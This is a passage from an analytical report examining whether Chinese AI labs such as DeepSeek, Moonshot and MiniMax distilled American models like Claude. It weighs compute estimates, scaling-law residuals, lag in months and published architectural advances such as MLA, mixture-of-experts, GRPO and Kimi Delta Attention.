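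Claude models never give these identifiers when describing themselves, so K3 probably didn't learn them from Claude's ordinary answers. Software that sends requests to Claude uses the identifiers to specify a version, and they may appear in the records of those requests. Moonshot could have trained K3 on records it collected itself, or scraped the identifiers from public code or the logs of other people's coding agents. The identifiers suggest which Claude version the text came from, but not how Moonshot got it.

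K3 beats Claude Opus 4.8 on most of the tests in Moonshot's comparison, but this does not show that it was distilled from a stronger model such as Fable. A student model can surpass its teacher if it also trains with reinforcement learning.

If Moonshot learned a lot from Opus 4.5 and nothing from Fable, Kratsios would be right that Moonshot distilled an American model but wrong about which one, and the 37-day gap would be irrelevant to that distillation. Someone could also prove that Fable came too late to matter and wrongly conclude that K3 gained nothing from Claude.

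### MiniMax's switch within a day

Anthropic observed the timing much more closely in MiniMax's case. It launched a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model.

This is better evidence than a gap between two releases. Anthropic saw accounts change their behaviour right after a launch, and it had already linked those accounts to MiniMax and found that their requests looked like the collection of training data. An ordinary customer might also try a new model at once, so the quick switch alone would prove little. Together with the other evidence, the switch makes it very likely that MiniMax wanted the newest outputs for its own training.

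Release dates can mislead even when distillation is taking place. MiniMax had been collecting answers from an older Claude model before the new one appeared, so measuring only from the newer model's launch to MiniMax's own release would miss that earlier collection. A prepared follower can also begin collecting within a day of a new model's launch, so most of the delay before its own next model comes from training and testing, which take time with or without a teacher model.

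### DeepSeek's alleged teachers

Release dates are most decisive when an accuser names both the teacher and the student. Several of the models that the September advisory lists as DeepSeek's teachers came out too late to have taught the original V3 or R1. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, by which time it could have collected three months of answers from Claude 3.7, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out too late even for that update. They could only have taught versions that DeepSeek released towards the end of the year or later, after the collection period given in the advisory had ended.

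The agencies may have combined evidence about several DeepSeek models into one entry. If so, DeepSeek could have distilled every model on the list at some point.

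## Compute estimates and the capability they leave unexplained

If a follower matches a leading model with a tenth of the training compute, it must have had some other advantage, and training on a teacher's outputs could be part of it. Analysts look for such advantages by estimating a model's training compute, predicting the test score that this much compute usually produces, and subtracting the prediction from the actual score to get what statisticians call a residual.

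The usual estimate of training compute, in arithmetic operations (FLOP), is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the network's weights) and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. DeepSeek's V3-Base has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

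The predicted score comes from a scaling law, an observed relationship between compute and performance. Scores can't keep rising at a steady rate because they stop at 100%, so researchers often convert a score $y$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{y}{1-y}$. A score of 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.41 and 70% becomes 0.85. On this scale, performance rises by roughly the same amount each time compute increases tenfold.

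Distillation should leave some capability unexplained by compute estimates because it can add very useful training data for little extra compute. Epoch AI now puts R1's fine-tuning set at about 4 billion tokens, down from its 2025 estimate of 6.4 billion. A single training pass over 4 billion tokens takes about $9 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, or 0.03% of V3-Base's total. If a teacher model had written the whole set, the student's score could have risen a lot while its estimated compute barely changed. The estimate excludes the compute that went into the teacher.

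### The "secret sauce" study

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used this approach on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, corrected it for lucky guesses, and fitted this equation:

$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

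Here $c_i$ is the training compute of model $i$. $\delta_t$ depends on which of three periods the model came out in, so it measures progress that all developers shared. $\nu_j$ depends on the developer, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remainder specific to model $i$. The researchers estimated $\beta_c$ at 0.79, so ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds.

Any of the other terms can be turned into a compute-efficiency factor, which is how many times less compute a model needs to reach the same score. For shared progress, the factor is

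$$M = 10^{\,\delta_t/\beta_c}$$

Between the first period and the last, $\delta_t$ rose by 0.69, which gives a factor of 7.5, while the compute used for the best model rose almost 5,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues conclude that scale accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier.

Distillation could still account for more than 10 to 20% of a follower's progress. The frontier models in the calculation were Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but the dispute is about companies that trail the frontier and have stronger models to learn from. Across all 809 models, scale explains only 32% of the variation in scores, differences between developers explain 14%, and 47% remains specific to individual models. The study also leaves out reasoning models, so it doesn't cover R1 or most of the Chinese models now in dispute.

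### Where a teacher's contribution ends up

The factors vary widely across developers. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors, treating the slope of 0.79 as exact. A factor of 1 means a company uses compute no better than the small developers in the sample.

| Developer | Compute-efficiency factor | Approximate range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 60.5 | 37–99 |
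| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2–550 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.2–380 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 | 2–22 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6–8 |

A developer's factor combines everything that distinguishes it from other developers, so DeepSeek's low factor does not show that it gained little from distillation. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models as one ingredient of a company's "secret sauce", along with fine-tuning strategies, good datasets and excellent engineering. A company could gain a factor of 3 from a teacher and lose most of it through weaker data.

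Much of Microsoft's factor may come from distillation. The paper doesn't name the company's models, but the best-known small Microsoft models of those years were the Phi series, and Microsoft openly trained Phi-4 on GPT outputs. The results by size fit that explanation. Among the major developers' models, Microsoft's were about 20 times as efficient as DeepSeek's below the median compute, but only 1.3 times as efficient above it. Even if all the small models were from the Phi series, though, the regression can't separate the effect of distillation from the effect of Microsoft's careful choice of training text.

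The study contains one clear case of distillation. The smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15% was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which needed about 50 times less compute than Google's Flan UL2, the first to reach that score. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down one of its own larger models and retraining what was left with the larger model as teacher. The study's estimate of $10^{21.4}$ FLOP is about what the retraining took. Minitron looks extremely efficient partly because this estimate leaves out the larger model's training, which produced most of Minitron's capability.

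A teacher's contribution can also end up in the other terms. If most developers started training on GPT-4's answers in the same year, the benefit would look like shared progress. If a company used a teacher for only one model, the benefit would appear in that model's residual. Many of the 809 models are fine-tuned versions of others, and when the researchers had no separate compute figure for the fine-tuning, they used the original model's compute. For those models, anything fine-tuning added, with or without a teacher, became part of the residual. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, the regression will attribute some of the methods' benefit to scale.

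### How large a residual would be unusual

If the equation predicts a score of 60% for a Chinese model that actually scores 70%, the difference in log-odds is 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44. Dividing by 0.79 gives 0.56, and $10^{0.56}$ is 3.6, so the model did as well as the equation predicts for one with 3.6 times its compute.

Models from the same developer often differ in efficiency by more than this factor of 3.6. After allowing for compute, release period and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. On a test of difficult mathematics, the ratio was 186. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 41-fold spread means that almost one model in five would beat its prediction by a factor of 3.6 or more.

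The conversion also depends on the sample. Among the major developers' models with above-median compute, ten times as much compute added only 0.47 to the log-odds. With that slope, the same ten-point surprise corresponds to 8.8 times as much compute.

Mistakes in estimating compute can matter even more. The study puts DeepSeek V3 at $10^{25.8}$ FLOP, which is what the formula gives if one counts all 671 billion parameters instead of only the 37 billion that the model uses on each token. DeepSeek's chips could not have done that much work in the training time AllMind AI gives, which is 2.79 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses peak speeds for such chips that imply they would have had to run at four to six times their maximum speed to reach $10^{25.8}$ FLOP. The lower estimate of $3.3 \times 10^{24}$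 FLOP requires 22 to 33% of the maximum speed, which is normal.

The correction changes the conclusion for V3. When the analysis excludes outside guesses about closed models, V3 is the best model of the last period, and its score is 1.8 higher in log-odds than Llama 2 70B's. With the study's compute figure, scale accounts for 1.5 of that, or about 80%. With the lower figure, it accounts for 0.5, or a little over a quarter. Subtracting another 0.7 for shared progress leaves about 0.65, which would make V3 almost seven times as efficient as Llama 2 70B. Refitting the whole equation would change these numbers somewhat. DeepSeek's engineering, its data and any help from a teacher could all have contributed to the difference in efficiency.

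### How much compute a teacher could save

Epoch AI considers whether a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on their models' outputs. Any of these would narrow the gap only if it helped the follower more than the leader, because a tenfold gap stays tenfold if both become three times as efficient.

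Followers probably don't have an advantage in inventing better methods. A shortage of chips gives their researchers a reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of compute, whereas a leader has more to lose if a huge training run fails. But labs need compute to test ideas, and the leaders can run many more experiments. They can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around \$350,000 a year, compared with \$100,000 to \$200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI therefore thinks the leaders are more likely to find new methods faster.

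Copying has limits too, because leaders can copy followers, especially those that publish their work. Epoch AI cites an economics finding that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3% when other companies working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%. An effect of that size doesn't suggest that copying could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, though market value and compute aren't directly comparable.

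Epoch AI finds the case for distillation more convincing. Its evidence includes Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, the open model Olmo 3, and OpenAI's "mini" models. Judging by its speed, GPT-5 mini plausibly has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI guesses from such cases that distillation gives a several-fold saving, but probably not a tenfold one. The saving could be much larger for a narrow skill.

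The cases are hard to combine because the savings are of different kinds. Olmo 3 saved training tokens, while GPT-5 mini saved parameters, and a model with fewer parameters may still need a lot of training. OpenAI could also give its small model GPT-5's full probabilities and hidden reasoning, which a Chinese customer would not normally get. Mini models do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge, so a comparison based on ordinary conversations may overstate how much of the larger model's ability they kept.

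### Converting compute into months

A saving in compute can be compared with the lags in earlier sections if we know how fast the frontier's effective compute is growing. Effective compute counts both larger training runs and better methods. If it grows by a factor of $g$ each year, a compute-efficiency factor of $F$ is worth

$$\text{months} = 12 \times \frac{\ln F}{\ln g}$$

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and better methods have made that compute 2 to 6 times as efficient each year. Multiplying these gives a $g$ of 10 to 30. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of 3, it saves 5.7 months at tenfold annual growth and 3.9 months at thirtyfold. A factor of 2 saves 3.6 or 2.4 months, respectively, and a factor of 5 saves 8.4 or 5.7.

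The same formula predicts how far a follower would trail if compute were its only disadvantage. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The table compares that average with the predicted lag.

| Leader's compute advantage | Predicted lag at $g = 10$ | Predicted lag at $g = 30$ | Months made up, given a 7-month lag |
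| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 5.7 months | 3.9 months | −1.3 to −3.1 |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 8.1 months | 5 to 1.1 |
| 30-fold | 17.7 months | 12 months | 10.7 to 5 |

With a tenfold compute disadvantage, Chinese labs have made up one to five months by means other than compute. But distillation's contribution could be larger than the number in the last column. If a lab's own methods were worse than the leaders' and set it back 4 months, distillation could have moved it forward 6 months and the total would still be only 2. For the same reason, a negative number wouldn't prove that distillation had contributed nothing.

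### How much improvement to expect without a teacher

Before attributing a follower's efficiency to distillation, one has to subtract the improvement that ordinary progress in methods would have produced. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that, after one year of such progress, reaching a given level of ability takes between 3 and 60 times less compute.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of 6 a year, with a full range of 1 to 50. The researchers used families of Llama models that Meta had trained at different sizes with the same methods and data. Models within a family differ mainly in compute, so the researchers could estimate how much ability extra compute adds and attribute the rest of the improvement over time to better methods. The Llama 2 models alone gave a rate of 4 a year, and the Llama 3.1 models gave 20.

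At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly later models reach a level that others have already reached. One of its calculations gives 16× a year instead of 60×, and it forecasts 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

The choice of rate makes a large difference for R1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train R1 and speculates that OpenAI used ten times as much for o1, which R1 roughly matched in tests. R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview. Over that time, ordinary progress would explain a factor of 1.5 of the tenfold gap at a rate of 3x a year, 1.9 at 6x, or 4.3 at 60x. That would leave a factor of 6.8, 5.3 or 2.3, respectively, for everything else, including DeepSeek's own ideas, any use of o1's outputs, and errors in the guess about o1.

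The estimates of ordinary progress may also include distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the measured gain could come from better data rather than new algorithms, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* counts distillation among such improvements in data. If many of the models used to estimate the rate of progress were distilled, subtracting that rate from a follower's efficiency would remove part of the effect of distillation. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models from their calculation because distillation can distort the relationship between compute and ability. But they can only exclude models known to be distilled, and whether the leading Chinese models were distilled is disputed.

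A single rate may not suit labs of different sizes either. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the efficiency gains it measures depend on scale, so a method can save a great deal of compute in a large training run and much less in a small one. Applying the leaders' rate to a follower with smaller runs would overestimate the follower's predicted score and understate its residual.

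### Hidden chips and uncounted experiments

If a lab secretly used three times as much compute as outsiders think, its model will look three times as efficient as it is. Epoch AI considers a saving of about that size plausible for distillation, so hidden compute could be mistaken for the whole effect of distillation. The same doubt applies to Kimi K3, because Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot both of distilling Fable and of training on advanced Nvidia servers.

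Estimating the compute used in an open model's final training doesn't require knowing how many chips the developer has, because the formula uses only parameters and tokens, and anyone can count the parameters in published weights. Hidden chips would make the estimate wrong only if the developer also misreported the number of tokens or spent extra compute that the formula misses. Such extra compute is most likely in reinforcement learning, where the model generates an enormous number of attempts and many of them never become training text.

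Hidden chips could do more to increase a lab's capacity for experiments. Known Chinese facilities are small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. But that comparison does not include machines that Chinese companies rent abroad.

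Denain and Wu show how much an estimate based on final training runs leaves out. MiniMax and Z.AI disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed in Hong Kong, and Denain and Wu compared it with the estimated cost of training each company's released models. The dollar amounts in the last column are calculated from Denain and Wu's percentages.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
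| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | \$5 billion | 9.6% | \$480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | \$141 million | 22.6% | \$32 million |
| Z.AI | July 2024 to June 2025 | \$216 million | 12.3% | \$27 million |

OpenAI's advantage was therefore about 15- to 18-fold in compute for final runs but 23- to 35-fold in all research compute. With $g$ at 10, a 35-fold advantage adds 3.5 months more to the predicted lag than an 18-fold one, which is comparable to the benefit one might expect from distillation.

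These shares could also provide evidence that scores don't. A follower that learns from the leaders, by reading their papers or training on their outputs, should need fewer experiments, leaving more of its budget for final runs. MiniMax, to which Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges, fits this prediction. But Z.AI's share is close to OpenAI's, even though the American agencies accuse Z.AI of distilling billions of tokens.

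MiniMax's high share may not have much to do with distillation either. Hailuo 02, a video model, accounts for about 40% of the estimated cost of MiniMax's final runs. Without the Hailuo models, Denain and Wu's central estimate of the share falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval from 6.4 to 23.5%. This is a lower bound, because they could not also remove the video research from the total. They consider the evidence inconclusive.

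### The \$5.6 million figure

DeepSeek's reported cost of \$5.6 million for V3 became famous because it seemed to show that a lab could build a leading model for a tiny fraction of what American companies were spending. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.79 million chip-hours by a rental price of \$2 an hour. The chip-hours are plausible, as the check on V3's compute shows, so the figure is a reasonable estimate of what it would have cost to rent chips for the final run.

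Some critics object that the figure leaves out most of DeepSeek's other costs. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had about 30,000 advanced Nvidia chips and had spent \$1.6 billion on equipment, plus \$944 million in running costs, according to TweakTown's *DeepSeek misled the AI market*. DeepSeek's \$5.6 million and SemiAnalysis's \$1.6 billion could both be right, because a company uses its chips for several years and many models. A third of those chips date from 2021, long before work on V3 began.

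A fairer estimate of V3's cost would include the experiments that led to it. If DeepSeek split its research compute between experiments and final training runs as OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.AI did, a final run of \$5.6 million would imply a total of \$25 million to \$58 million. This is up to about ten times the cost of the final run but still far below OpenAI's \$5 billion.

The American agencies object instead that the figure omits the cost of distilled data, though SecureWorld notes that the agencies rely on DeepSeek's own technical report and give no independent account of the costs. The queries used to obtain that data were probably cheap, and their price does not affect the estimate of V3's training compute.

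V3's final training run was also less unusual than the headlines suggested. It took 2.79 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 4 models took between 2.38 million and 5 million by AllMind AI's figures. The low cost alone is therefore poor evidence that DeepSeek had a secret teacher model. The comparison doesn't rule out a teacher either, because Meta trained some of the Llama 4 models alongside a much larger model that served as their teacher.

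## Algorithmic advances made by follower labs

DeepSeek spent little on V3 partly because it changed the design of the network and the way it did the arithmetic. It published both changes, so outsiders can check this explanation. It can't have learned them by training on an American model's outputs, because those outputs don't reveal how the model's network is built. New designs are therefore some of the clearest evidence that follower labs do their own research.

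A teacher model could still help with that research indirectly. According to Moonshot's launch post for Kimi K3, an early version of the model did most of the team's kernel optimisation, the work of speeding up the small programs that run on the chips. If K3 learned some of its coding from Claude, Claude also contributed a little to that engineering.

### Storing less for each token

A language model uses a mechanism called attention to take account of earlier tokens as it writes. In every layer, it computes a key for each token, which helps determine how relevant that token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information passed on to them. The model keeps both in memory to avoid recomputing them. V3 has 128 attention heads that do this in parallel, and each head needs a key and a value of 128 numbers per token. Stored in the ordinary way, one token's keys and values would take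 up 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per layer.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA), which it introduced with V2 in 2024, stores a compressed summary instead. If $h_t$ is the network's internal description of token $t$, the model computes

$$c_t = W^{D}h_t, \qquad k_t = W^{K}c_t, \qquad v_t = W^{V}c_t$$

where the $W$s are tables of numbers learned in training. The model stores only the short summary $c_t$ and recovers the keys $k_t$ and values $v_t$ of all the heads from it. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it also has to store one small extra key that records the token's position. The summary has 512 numbers and the extra key 64, so V3 stores 576 numbers per layer, 57 times fewer than 32,768.

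Over V3's 61 layers, this comes to 70 kilobytes per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares that with 328 kilobytes for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B and 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A 100,000-token conversation would take up 7 gigabytes in V3 and 52 in the Llama model. The Qwen and Llama models already used an older technique in which several heads share keys and values, so MLA's advantage over common practice was five- to sevenfold, not 57-fold.

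MLA mainly reduces the resources needed to run a finished model. But Lambert notes that generating attempts takes up most of the computing in reinforcement learning, so MLA also reduces the resources needed for that stage of training.

### Using a small part of the network for each token

A mixture-of-experts model divides parts of each layer into many smaller networks, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and uses only the few with the highest scores, so the model can have a huge number of parameters but do little arithmetic per token. Google researchers had applied this idea to language models by 2017, and their later GShard system sent each token to two experts.

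In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) split the experts into smaller ones, so that each can specialise more. Choosing 2 experts out of 16 allows 120 combinations. Cutting each expert into four lets the router choose 8 out of 64 for the same amount of computation, which allows over 4.4 billion. They also made some experts active for every token, so that the others don't each have to learn the same common knowledge. They credit earlier researchers with a prototype of this second idea.

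In one test, DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts model with 2 billion parameters matched a GShard model with 1.5 times the expert parameters and computation. In another, a 16-billion-parameter version matched DeepSeek's dense 7-billion-parameter model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with about 40% of the computation. Both models in the second test were trained on the same 2 trillion tokens. If that text included answers from American models, both models learned from them, so the answers can't explain why one needed less computation. Few other comparisons in this dispute control for what a model may have learned from a teacher.

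Zhao and colleagues estimate that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. Most of that difference comes simply from using a mixture of experts, which DeepSeek did not invent.

### Comparing a model's attempts with one another

Reinforcement learning requires a way to assign credit to each attempt. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that OpenAI researchers published in 2017, trains a second network, called a critic or value model, to predict how well an attempt will turn out. PPO then makes attempts that do better than predicted more likely. The critic is often as large as the model being trained, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025).

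DeepSeek's group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the critic. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and the software compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

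In his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert says that GRPO keeps two copies of the model's weights in memory, while PPO keeps three. He adds that developers often run GRPO with many more attempts per problem, which uses up some of the memory saved.

DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm it had published in February 2024. That was seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview, so DeepSeek can't have taken the algorithm from o1. But *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that if all of the model's attempts at a problem fail, they all score zero and the model learns almost nothing. A teacher model's example solutions could still help it get its first correct answers.

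### Training with 8-bit numbers

Developers usually train language models with 16-bit numbers. In theory, 8-bit numbers double the speed of the main calculations, but an 8-bit number can take only 256 different values. To fit a set of numbers into the range those values cover, the software divides them all by a common scaling factor. If the largest is 10,000, one as small as 0.01 rounds to zero.

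DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scaling factor, so that an extreme value affected only the numbers in its group. Each group was 128 numbers for the signals passing through the network and a block of 128 by 128 for the weights. DeepSeek also found that Nvidia's H800 chips lost accuracy when adding up long series of 8-bit products, with errors of almost 2% in one test. Its software therefore moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. DeepSeek kept the most sensitive parts of the network at higher precision.

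To check the method, DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each, and their prediction error stayed within 0.25% of that of the 16-bit versions. The V3 report cites earlier low-precision work, including Nvidia's. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), by outside researchers, confirms that none of the earlier 8-bit schemes it examined had used groups as small as 128. It also calls for more rigorous tests of whether such schemes match 16-bit training.

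### The architectures of DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3

The main advances of 2026 reduce the computation a model needs to handle very long texts, such as the record of an agent's work over several hours. In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the total computation.

DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of layer that avoid most of this work. One kind merges the keys and values of every few tokens into a single entry, then uses only the most relevant entries. The other merges many more tokens into each entry and uses all of them. In the smaller V4-Flash, this second kind merges 128 tokens at a time, which reduces a million tokens to about 7,800 entries. Both kinds also keep the most recent tokens in full. DeepSeek estimates that, at a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27% as many operations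 per token as V3.2 and 10% as much attention memory.

V4 also changes how information passes between layers. Networks normally add each layer's output to a running total. ByteDance researchers had proposed keeping several totals and mixing them, but DeepSeek found that this often made training unstable. DeepSeek therefore required the matrix of mixing weights to have no negative entries and every row and column to add up to 1, which prevents the mixing from amplifying the signal.

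Kimi K3 uses a different solution for long texts, called Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), in 69 of its 93 layers. Each head keeps one 128-by-128 table of numbers and updates it as the model processes the text, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The table never grows, whereas an ordinary head of the same width stores 256 numbers per token and would need more memory than KDA after 64 tokens. Because a fixed-size table can't hold everything, the remaining 24 layers use a version of DeepSeek's MLA that can still access the whole text. In an earlier Moonshot model, KDA cut memory use by up to 75% and made output up to six times as fast at a million tokens, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

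Another main change in K3 is "attention residuals", which let each layer learn which groups of earlier layers to draw on. In Moonshot's experiments, a model with this feature matched an ordinary one trained with 25% more compute. K3 also has 896 experts and uses 16 of them for each token. Moonshot reports that all these changes, "together with refined training and data recipes", made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2.

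### Checking whether an advance is genuine

Open weights let outsiders confirm that a company used the design it describes. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) found K3's 69 KDA layers and 24 MLA layers in the configuration Moonshot released. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) examined 186 of the learned settings that K3 uses to choose among earlier layers. For *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), researchers ran V4-Flash on their own chips and found both kinds of layers that DeepSeek describes. But the weights don't show who had the idea first or how much it saved.

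Controlled comparisons like Dai and colleagues' measure the saving, but the developer usually runs them and chooses the baseline, so replication by others is better evidence. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) built Moonshot's method into standard Qwen3 designs and then modified the method. The modified version had 8.2% lower prediction error than an ordinary network of 7.6 billion parameters. This work did not use Moonshot's training data, so the benefit does not depend on anything Moonshot may have taken from Claude.

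Adoption is also good evidence that an idea works, because a company that builds a large model on a bad idea wastes a lot of money. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion parameters that uses MLA. Its developers chose 64 attention heads partly because of Moonshot's findings. Moonshot had started from a design like DeepSeek-V3's, then halved the number of heads and increased the experts from 256 to 384 after its own tests, according to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025). Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that K3.1 Pro replaced K3's MLA layers with DeepSeek's newer sparse attention.

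Adoption by Anthropic, Google or OpenAI would be even stronger evidence, since they can afford to test every alternative. But they publish little about the architecture of their best models, so outsiders can rarely tell whether they have adopted a Chinese method.

By these standards, fine-grained experts and MLA are well supported. Moonshot's 2.5-fold figure is much less well supported, because it combines several changes and nobody outside the company has reproduced the comparison with K2.

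### What the advances leave unexplained

MLA and the other advances make it cheaper for a model to learn coding and tool use from examples, practice problems and grades, but they don't supply that material. DeepSeek trained separate V4 specialists for areas such as mathematics and coding, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with GRPO. The design of V4's attention layers doesn't show who wrote the fine-tuning examples.

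Many of the advances also build on other people's published work. KDA extends Gated DeltaNet, which researchers at MIT and Nvidia developed. Raschka finds that K3 compresses its experts in essentially the same way as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. V4 uses an attention technique that DeepSeek credits to OpenAI, among others. It also uses Muon, a training method that Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024 and Moonshot later adapted. Adopting a published method is neither distillation nor independent invention. MLA counts as an advance by Chinese labs as a group, but Moonshot copied it.

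A lab can also innovate in how it distils. Lambert calls making good use of a teacher's outputs "fundamentally a research problem", and he expects that Chinese labs innovate greatly at it because they are short of chips. If a lab finds a better way to choose questions for Claude and filter the answers, the improvement depends on both the lab's research and Claude, so it belongs in the joint share.

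The published record may also make followers look more inventive than leaders, because Chinese labs now publish much more about their methods than the American leaders do. An outsider who counted recent papers would miss most of what the leaders have discovered. Epoch AI doubts that labs with less compute innovate faster. It praises the research taste behind MLA and GRPO, but notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

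### How many months the advances could be worth

The formula for compute-efficiency factors can also convert some of the reported savings into months. The two columns on the right show the results if the leaders' effective compute grows tenfold or thirtyfold a year.

| Advance and comparison | Factor | Months at tenfold growth | Months at thirtyfold growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention residuals against an ordinary network | 1.25 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
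| DeepSeekMoE against GShard | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeekMoE against a dense model | 2.5 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Kimi K3 against Kimi K2, including data | 2.5 | 4.8 | 3.2 |

The two DeepSeekMoE rows show that a follower's gain from DeepSeek's design depends on the leader's own methods. If the leader still trained dense models, the follower would gain three to five months on it. The gain would be about two months at most if the leader already used something like GShard, and zero if the leader had an equally good design of its own.

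GRPO and 8-bit training are missing from the table because neither has a measured factor of this kind. An 8-bit multiplication still counts as one operation, so 8-bit training lets a lab do more training on the same chips without making each operation more useful. It would appear in the estimates as extra compute. MLA and V4's attention mostly save memory or computation on long texts, so their value depends on how much long text a lab generates.

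V3's published design explains a good deal of its efficiency. After correcting V3's compute and allowing for progress that all developers shared, V3 appeared almost seven times as efficient as Llama 2 70B, a dense model. If DeepSeek's mixture of experts contributed a factor of 2.5, about 2.7 would remain for data, other engineering and any help from a teacher model. In a preliminary test at 145 billion parameters, Dai and colleagues matched a dense model with 28.5% of the computation. That is a factor of 3.5, which would leave only 1.9. Both remainders are rough, because the allowance for shared progress may already include some of the industry's move to mixtures of experts.

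K3 came out about a year after K2 and improved on it 2.5-fold, though some of that gain may have come from Claude through the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the yearly improvement in methods at 2- to 6-fold, so K3's gain is near the bottom of the range. It could have kept Moonshot from falling another three to five months behind the leaders, but it would not have closed the gap unless they improved more slowly than usual.

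A follower with a tenth of the leaders' compute would have to make up one to five months to trail them by only seven. One advance like DeepSeek's could account for most or all of that without any distillation, if the leaders had nothing similar. But the leaders can also copy published methods, so the advantage probably shrinks within a few months. The lasting effect could therefore plausibly be anywhere from zero to about five months, and the lower half of that range seems more likely.

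## Training experiments with and without a teacher's outputs

Nobody has published a pair of training runs for a frontier language model, one with a teacher's outputs and one without. But researchers have run smaller experiments, and some of the most useful come from DeepSeek.

### Learning to reason without examples

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe training R1-Zero from V3's pre-trained base by RLVR alone. They gave the model problems in mathematics, coding and logic, told it to write out its reasoning before answering, and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. In each of 10,400 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1.

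DeepSeek then built R1 in several stages, starting again from V3's base model. The last column shows AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to everyday requests.

| Version | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero | RLVR, no examples | 77.9% | 75.8% | 24.7% |
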